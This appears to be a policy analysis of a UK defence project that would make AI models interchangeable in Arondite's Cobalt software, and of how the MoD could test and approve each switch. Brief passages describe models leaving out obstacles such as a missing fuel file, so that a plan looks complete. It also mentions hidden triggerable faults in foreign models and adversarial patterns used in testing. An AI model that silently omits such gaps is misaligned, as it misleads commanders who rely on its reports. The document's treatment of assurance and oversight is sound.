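Arondite's project, Sovereign Harness, will add what the Cabinet Office calls "two new novel AI capabilities" to Cobalt. Neither the government nor Arondite appears to have said what they are. The ability to switch models may be one of them, or both may depend on it.

The name is a clue to the work involved, because engineers call the software around an AI model a harness. It gives the model instructions and data, and controls which tools the model can use. On the imaginary patrol, the harness would pass the night's sightings to the language model, specify the report's length and stop the model from sending orders to the drone.

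If an engineer costs £150,000 a year, including an office and equipment, £3.1 million pays for about 20 engineers for a year, equal to a quarter of Arondite's current staff. A team of that size could connect a range of existing models and test them with a few units, but it could not train a large model of its own for that money.

The Cabinet Office says the project will complement Arondite's work with the Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade, so they are the obvious places for the first trials. But the defence competition asked for much more than equipping two formations well. Sovereign AI described forces that work "from enterprise to edge", meaning from office computers to soldiers in the field, at every level of secrecy and often without a connection.

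### How software can make models interchangeable

Suppose a program sends the patrol's sightings directly to one supplier's model, in that supplier's required format. It sends requests to the model in the same way in 200 other places, for tasks ranging from translating a radio message to checking a fuel plan. To change supplier, engineers would have to find and rewrite all 201 requests.

Arondite's design is not public, but programmers have a general method for avoiding this. They start with a common interface, a fixed format in which the rest of the software sends requests to a model and receives the results. For example, the program might send a list of sightings and request a summary of up to 100 words, with each position given as latitude and longitude. The request would be the same whichever model handled it.

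Each model then needs an adapter, a small program that converts the common request into the model's input format and converts the answer back. Engineers can add a model by writing one adapter, without changing the 201 requests.

Data and permissions stay outside the model. If the unit keeps its maps, past reports and standing instructions in its own database, a new model can use them from the first day. If the old model could read the map but not direct a drone, its replacement should have the same limits, even if it is more capable.

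Before switching models, engineers run the new model on past tasks with known answers and compare its results with the old model's. They keep the old model ready in case the new one fails in use.

Companies such as Traefik already sell this kind of software to businesses. Traefik says customers can use it to switch models, run them on computers cut off from the internet and keep one record of all requests. But most of those customers have reliable power and plenty of memory, and a mistake in an office summary rarely endangers anyone.

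### Why a swap is harder than it sounds

An adapter can change the form of an answer, but it cannot make one model behave like another. Engineers write a model's instructions by trial and error. If the old model rambled, they might have told it several times to be brief. A new model that follows the same instructions more closely might leave out the time of a sighting, which the commander needs.

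A new model can cause errors just by presenting its answers in a different form. If it gave longitude before latitude, a vehicle near Tromsø, at about 70° north and 19° east, would appear on the map in the Arabian Sea. Someone would notice that at once, but they might miss positions rounded to the nearest kilometre, which could put the vehicle on the wrong side of a fjord.

Tool use can also cause problems when the model changes. A language model can use other software, for example to look up a drone's remaining battery life. The old model might have done this before every suggestion, while the new one sometimes gives a figure without checking. Or the new model might check every ten seconds and fill a weak radio link with requests.

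Image-recognition models often attach a score to each result, and a unit might set its software to raise the alarm at 90%. If the old model was right nine times out of ten at that score and the new one only seven, false alarms would rise from 10 in every 100 alarms to 30, even though nobody had changed a setting and the screen looked the same. Engineers would need to set a new threshold for the new model, using pictures from the kind of terrain where the unit works.

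At the edge, away from fast internet, the model also has to fit on the local hardware. The table compares three open-weight models of very different sizes. Its figures are based on an assumed half a byte per weight and a field radio speed of one megabit a second.

| Model | Weights | Memory for the weights | Time to send by radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizzy-7B (British) | 7 billion | 3.5 gigabytes | 8 hours |
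| Nemotron 3 Super (American) | 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | 5.6 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Chinese) | 284 billion | 142 gigabytes | 13 days |

A computer with 16 gigabytes of memory, carried in a soldier's pack, could hold only Lizzy-7B. Sending even that model by radio would take eight hours, which could let an enemy find the transmitter. Units would more likely load new models in barracks or carry them forward on a memory stick. Headquarters might therefore have the new model for days or weeks while some patrols still had the old one, and the two models might describe the same vehicle differently.

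Power is also limited. A battery that stores 150 watt-hours runs a 30-watt computer for five hours. If a new model raised the computer's power use to 60 watts, the battery would last two and a half hours, and the soldiers would have to carry a second battery or use the model less.

The variety of chips makes the work even harder. Doubleword's engineers had to repair and retune code to run one model well on one kind of chip. The forces' vehicles, ships and packs may contain several kinds, so Arondite might have to repeat this work for each combination of model and chip. Units at the edge could end up choosing between three or four small models that engineers have prepared in advance, while headquarters chooses from a much wider range.

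### Dependence on American models

Switching models protects the MoD best when suppliers fail one at a time. But a US export order like the one that cut off Claude Fable 5 in June could cover several American companies at once. If every model connected to Cobalt were American, switching would not help in that case.

Strong alternatives are scarce. Fortune (2026) cites figures from the research firm Epoch AI showing that the United States and China together hold 90% of the world's computing power. It names Cohere in Toronto and Mistral in Paris among the few prominent developers of large models elsewhere. The MoD is unlikely to want a Chinese model for planning operations. A hidden fault is a tolerable risk when a model sorts letters to a council, but a much more serious one when an enemy might know how to trigger it.

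Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, wants democracies to stop renting critical AI from a few foreign suppliers. Just after the June order, he described the alternative to sovereign AI as "digital serfdom" in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice* (Gomez, 2026). Cohere sells an alternative to those suppliers, so Gomez gains if governments agree. A Canadian model would also be foreign to Britain, but the MoD would be safer with models from two countries than from one, because the US and Canadian governments are unlikely to withdraw them at the same time.

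A patrol without a connection faces a different problem. The developer of a closed model normally keeps it on its own computers or in data centres it trusts, partly because anyone who captured a copy could use it. The patrol will therefore mostly rely on open-weight models. These perform less well, but they give the patrol more independence than headquarters, which can use the best model available but can lose access to it overnight.

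The MoD could cover both cases by keeping a good open-weight model installed at headquarters and using it regularly. A reserve model that nobody has tried for a year may no longer work with the current software, and staff who have never used it would have to learn its faults during a crisis.

### Dependence on Cobalt

If the forces can change every model but reach them all through Cobalt, they might become locked into Cobalt instead of a particular model. Nexithon Technologies argues that the more systems Cobalt connects, the more it would cost to replace.

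The connections alone might not be a great obstacle. If an engineer at a rival company needed a month to connect each of 50 products, a team of ten could finish in five months. The MoD would also have to approve the new software for secret networks and retrain thousands of soldiers, probably one unit at a time. During the change, units on different software might struggle to share a map, which is the problem Cobalt was supposed to solve.

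Arondite responds that it built Cobalt to work with anything. Blyth told Biggs that it was "completely agnostic" about hardware and software. That is valuable to a commander who wants to add a drone from a new maker, but it gives little indication of how easily the MoD could remove Cobalt and keep the drones, data and models working together.

For that, the MoD would need open interfaces, with published specifications that any company could use. Arondite has not published the interface standards or communications protocols for the commando deployment, according to a trade report that Nexithon Technologies cites. Some secrecy is reasonable in military software, but others have been more open. In September the German arms company Rheinmetall published interfaces for its connecting software, Battlesuite, so that outside developers could build on it. The US Army held an event called Operation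 Jailbreak largely to get its suppliers to publish theirs.

A company that publishes its interface can still decide when it changes and whose products work best with it. Anduril's Lattice connects many companies' products for the US Army, and Nexithon Technologies argues that it is open enough for others to join, but that Anduril keeps it closed enough to retain most of the value. The MoD would be better protected if it controlled the specification itself and required Cobalt and any rival to follow it.

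Ministers can reply that depending on a British company is much less dangerous than depending on a foreign one. The developers work in the UK under British law, and the government could try to block a hostile takeover. No foreign government could order Arondite to switch off Cobalt. But British ownership would not stop a sole supplier from raising its prices, and a young company with ambitious spending plans might run out of money. The MoD could prepare for that by having an independent firm hold a copy of Cobalt's source code and release it if Arondite collapsed. This is a common arrangement for software that a customer cannot do without.

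Because Arondite owns its intellectual property and can sell the product to Norway and other allies, it has a reason to keep improving it. Those sales would also make the company less likely to fail. The government's right to use the project's results balances Arondite's ownership, and is most useful if those results can work outside Cobalt. The MoD could ask for the adapters, the instructions written for each model and the test tasks in a form that another company's software can read. A rival could then build on that work, though Arondite would still know its own system best.

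## Checking a model before and after the military switches to it

With a common interface, engineers can replace an AI model in minutes, but they cannot reuse the evidence that the old model was safe. Suppose the MoD approves a planning tool after months of trials with one model inside it. With another model, the same tool might suggest better routes but make worse fuel estimates. If the forces repeat every trial at every switch, they lose much of the speed they want from Arondite's software, but if they skip the trials, commanders will rely on a tool that nobody has tested in its current form.

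Even two versions of one company's model can differ in unexpected ways. For example, a new version might break fewer rules than the old one but fail more often to mention an obstacle to its work, such as a missing file.

The omissions could matter more to a military headquarters than the improvement, because a plan written without the file on fuel stocks can look complete. The fix is in Codex, so a customer who connects the same model to different software would have to write and test its own instructions.

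### The rules in JSP 936

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive known as JSP 936, contains the Ministry of Defence's rules on AI. It applies from early research until a system leaves service. It covers software that recognises vehicles, plans operations or helps with personnel decisions, but excludes common office tools when their output carries little risk.

Teams must give each use of AI one of five risk ratings, which determines who approves it:

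| Rating | Who approves the use |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The service or agency responsible, which can delegate the decision |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent under-secretary, a senior civil servant, or in exceptional cases ministers |

Each use of a model has its own risk rating, so one model can have several. A translation model might pose a minor risk when translating a training manual and a severe one when translating intercepted radio messages about a possible target. If Cobalt used that model for both jobs, replacing it would mean reviewing both ratings.

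Teams rate a tool's risk by combining the likelihood of harm with its severity, assuming that their safeguards work. An officer who checks every plan can therefore lower the tool's rating. But that officer has learned to look for the old model's typical mistakes and may miss the new one's. The MoD put its detailed method for rating risks in a second document, which was not public in mid-2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page produced with the MoD's research laboratory.

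Each system also needs a defined set of operating conditions, called its operational design domain. For image recognition on a drone, these might be daylight, snow and a height of 50 to 300 metres. Teams must test the system throughout these conditions and at their limits, and show that it behaves safely beyond them. Once it is in use, they must monitor the conditions and the system's performance "at an appropriate rate", which could mean every few seconds for a drone and once a month for a personnel tool. If a system behaves unacceptably, they must take it out of use.

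When a team updates a model, it must test the model's old skills as well as its new ones, because further training can weaken the old ones. Before anyone reuses a model, the person responsible for the risk must know its assumptions and weaknesses. The directive has no specific rule for replacing one supplier's model with another's. Together, the existing rules clearly call for new tests, but they leave open how many are needed and whether any of the old model's results still count.

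The Ministry of Defence (MoD) requires a documented origin for all the data used to train and test a model. This requirement is especially hard to meet because developers of closed models rarely disclose where their data came from, and many developers of open-weight models don't either. Pollard told Parliament in October 2025 that AI from outside suppliers must meet the same standards as AI built within the MoD. However, teams can adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. This exception could easily become the normal route for the most capable models.

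### What the MoD found when it reviewed itself

Seventeen defence organisations, from the Royal Navy to the Ministry of Defence Police, have each named a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the organisation has the right processes and reports on them every year. If Arondite connected an American or Canadian model to Cobalt, the officer responsible would have to be satisfied that it met British policy. But the officers do not test or certify systems, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

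That review, published less than a year after JSP 936, drew on the officers' first statements. The MoD said its adoption of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". More than half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and most understood well where they were using AI. But every statement mentioned the need for skilled people, and the MoD called the shortage its most significant challenge. Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms, and the MoD had not finished turning its general policy into guidance for particular uses.

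The MoD was assessing itself, so its admissions are more convincing than its praise. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) also examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive.

Frequent switching would make the staff shortage worse. If checking each switch took two specialists four weeks, and 100 tools each changed model twice a year, the checks would take 1,600 weeks of work a year. That would occupy about 36 full-time specialists, if each works 45 weeks a year.

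The MoD would also need a complete list of the tools that use each model. After a Freedom of Information request, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that the MoD leaves individual staff to verify AI output. Policy documents are very different from weapons, but if the MoD's records of its operational software were no better, it could not know which tools to retest.

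### The tests available so far

The Defence AI Centre, the Ministry of Defence's central AI unit, built the AI Model Arena with Advai, a British AI company, and the government investment fund NSSIF. The Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. For a model that detects vehicles, the Arena might test robustness with pictures taken in fog and security with a painted pattern designed to fool the model. The ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes the Arena as a first filter, with more thorough tests to follow before deployment.

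The taskforce set up in June is already using it. In September, the Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited companies to compete on image recognition for swarms of drones. Companies would first run their models on a set of test data, then work with military users on more realistic data. These two stages were planned for 16 September to 30 October, with a third in early 2027.

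That is quick for defence purchasing, but the first two stages alone take 44 days, about a quarter of the six months in which Knighton expects the best models to change. The competition is also designed for choosing suppliers, but a model already in service needs checks too. CSIS found that the Arena had not been made permanent and had no defined way to use its results in later monitoring.

Defence teams also use model cards, which are short records of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits. The Defence AI Centre supplies a template. Whittaker explains in *AI and Defence* that teams also need a system card, which describes the whole tool and its surroundings. After a switch, a team would need a card for the new model and a revised system card, and someone would still have to run the tests that provide the information for them.

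The test that would best suit Arondite's project is still only an idea. In the June letter, the Ministry of Defence said that it and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI, would "explore" ways to evaluate any model from any supplier for any task. Neither appears to have announced that this work has begun. Covering any task is hard, because testers need different questions for a model that plans flights than for one that reads fuel tables, and they must know the right answers to both sets.

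### An invented switch in a planning tool

Suppose staff at the Permanent Joint Headquarters use an AI tool to plan the evacuation of British citizens from a coastal city. The tool suggests flights, routes and fuel stops, and officers decide which to use. The staff want to replace the tool's language model, Model A, with a faster one from another supplier, Model B.

The team begins with the risk rating, which is moderate because officers check every plan. If Model B will only do the same job, the rating might stay the same. If it will also book aircraft by itself, the team has to assess the risk again and may need more senior approval.

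Next, the team asks the supplier about Model B's training, known weaknesses and dependence on foreign technology, and reads the terms of use. Hogan Lovells describes a fictional tool whose supplier forbids its use for selecting targets. The customer uses it to sort sensor data, but some of the results later help officers decide where to send a drone, and the supplier and customer disagree about whether this breaks the terms. If Model B's supplier had stricter terms than Model A's, the headquarters could lose its planning tool in the middle of an operation.

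The tool is approved for evacuating up to 2,000 people, using reports less than six hours old. The team tests Model B with 50, 2,000 and 5,000 evacuees, and gives it some reports that are two days old. Outside the approved limits, the tool should warn the officers instead of producing a confident plan.

Both models then attempt 200 problems from past exercises, for which experienced planners have agreed what a sound plan must include. Model A passes 184 and Model B passes 190, but their results differ on 22 problems. Model B solves 14 that Model A failed, and fails eight that Model A solved.

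In five of those eight, the team had deliberately removed a file, and Model B made a plan without mentioning that the file was missing. The team adds an instruction to list any missing information, then runs all 200 problems again because the new instruction might have made the model worse at other problems.

Even a perfect score would not rule out rare faults. If a fault affects 1.5% of plans, the chance that 200 random tests all miss it is 0.985^200, or about 5%. For a fault that affects one plan in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000 tests to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

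Engineers now install Model B on the headquarters' own network, where the hardware and data may differ from those in the tests. For two weeks, officers keep working with Model A while Model B makes its own plans in the background. The officers compare the two models and learn how Model B tends to behave.

A named officer then approves the switch, and the team keeps Model A ready. Specialists check every plan for the first month and one in ten after that. The team has agreed in advance to go back to Model A if officers have to correct more than 8% of the new plans. If the headquarters later wants to use the tool for flood relief, the tool needs new tests even though the model is the same.

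The next switch should be quicker because the team can reuse the 200 problems. But if a contractor wrote and owns them, the MoD may have to pay for them twice.

### Contracts for models that change

CSIS recommends filling the gaps in the MoD's standard terms with clauses that state the ministry's rights over training data, model weights, test data and settings. It also recommends that a neutral third party hold copies, so the MoD could recover them if a supplier failed or refused access. Developers of closed models are unlikely to hand over their weights, so this would work best for smaller, specialised models.

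Another proposal is a minimum notice period before a supplier withdraws or significantly changes a model, which would give the forces time to test a replacement. It would not have helped in June, when Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 in response to a US government order.

A system can also get worse after delivery without anyone touching the model. If an enemy starts covering its vehicles with a new kind of netting, a model trained on older pictures will find fewer of them. JSP 936 requires monitoring, but CSIS found that the MoD had not turned this into specific contract terms. It recommends that contracts:

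- pay for monitoring and retraining throughout a system's life
- list the events that call for a decision on retraining, such as falling accuracy or reports of incidents from users
- name the person who makes that decision

CSIS also proposes a faster way to reapprove models after routine updates, such as retraining on recent data for the same job. Bigger changes would still need full checks. A switch to another supplier's model would probably count as a bigger change, so the proposal would do little to speed up the switches that Arondite's software is meant to allow. The MoD could avoid this delay by approving three or four models for the same job in advance and treating a switch between them as routine.

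CSIS suggests easing the shortage of specialists by buying tests from accredited companies that did not help build the system. Independent tests also strengthen the MoD's position with suppliers. In February 2026, the US military faced losing an AI system it used across its operations, after a disagreement with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. According to techUK's *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance*, the military had no adequate substitute and no independent way to judge the system's behaviour.

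### The cost of waiting

Slow checks can also lead to deaths. Suppose 20 attack drones a day approach a base, and the current detection model misses 10 in every 100 while a new model misses five. If the checks take 90 days, 1,800 drones will arrive, and the old model will miss 90 more of them than the new one would have. But if the new model sometimes mistakes a friendly helicopter for a drone, skipping the checks could kill the crew.

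*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a paper on American defence, lists uncertainty about testing and assurance among the causes of slow adoption and calls for both speed and rigour. The Ministry of Defence accepted in its review that poor assurance can lead the forces to use a system too early or too late.

Under JSP 936, a team may be able to move faster by arguing that a new system is no riskier than the person or software it replaces, so the detection model would not have to be perfect. The comparison is harder when the two make different kinds of mistakes, because there is no formula for how many missed drones are as bad as one attack on a friendly helicopter.

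The harm from waiting also depends on the situation. The evacuation planners can wait a month for Model B with little harm because Model A still works, but the base under attack may lose people every day. The MoD could prepare test problems in peacetime for the uses most likely to become urgent, which would leave less work to do in a war.

### Who answers for the use of force

The MoD says that humans, not machines, are accountable for decisions, above all those on lethal force. Knighton promised clear human accountability for every decision on lethal force. JSP 936 requires "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. That wording does not require a person to approve every shot, and the right amount of involvement can vary between systems. Under the directive, AI that contributes to the use of force gets special attention and is referred to the MoD's AI policy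 unit when the risk is high enough.

Human oversight does not guarantee that a model's mistakes will be caught. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an American strike on a school during the Iran war. An AI algorithm reportedly identified the target, allegedly from out-of-date data, and human oversight failed to catch the error. An officer who sees only the same outdated data as the model is a weak safeguard, and a team that relies on that officer may underestimate the risk. Cole and Wilkinson call for mandatory testing and more openness about how Britain deploys military AI.

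Changing the model makes the officer's job even harder, because the officer remains accountable but has less experience of the new model's mistakes. The Ministry of Defence requires teams to involve users in testing software updates, and says training is critical in helping users judge how far to trust a system.

The Cabinet Office does not explain in its announcement how any of these rules will apply to Sovereign Harness, who will pay for the tests, or whether a unit in the field could change models on its own authority. Because JSP 936 covers research as well as finished systems, the project should have a risk assessment from the start. Arondite could build some of the checks into the software by blocking any model the MoD has not approved for a task, and by recording which model produced each answer. Investigators would need that record after a bad decision, especially if the unit had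 changed models since.
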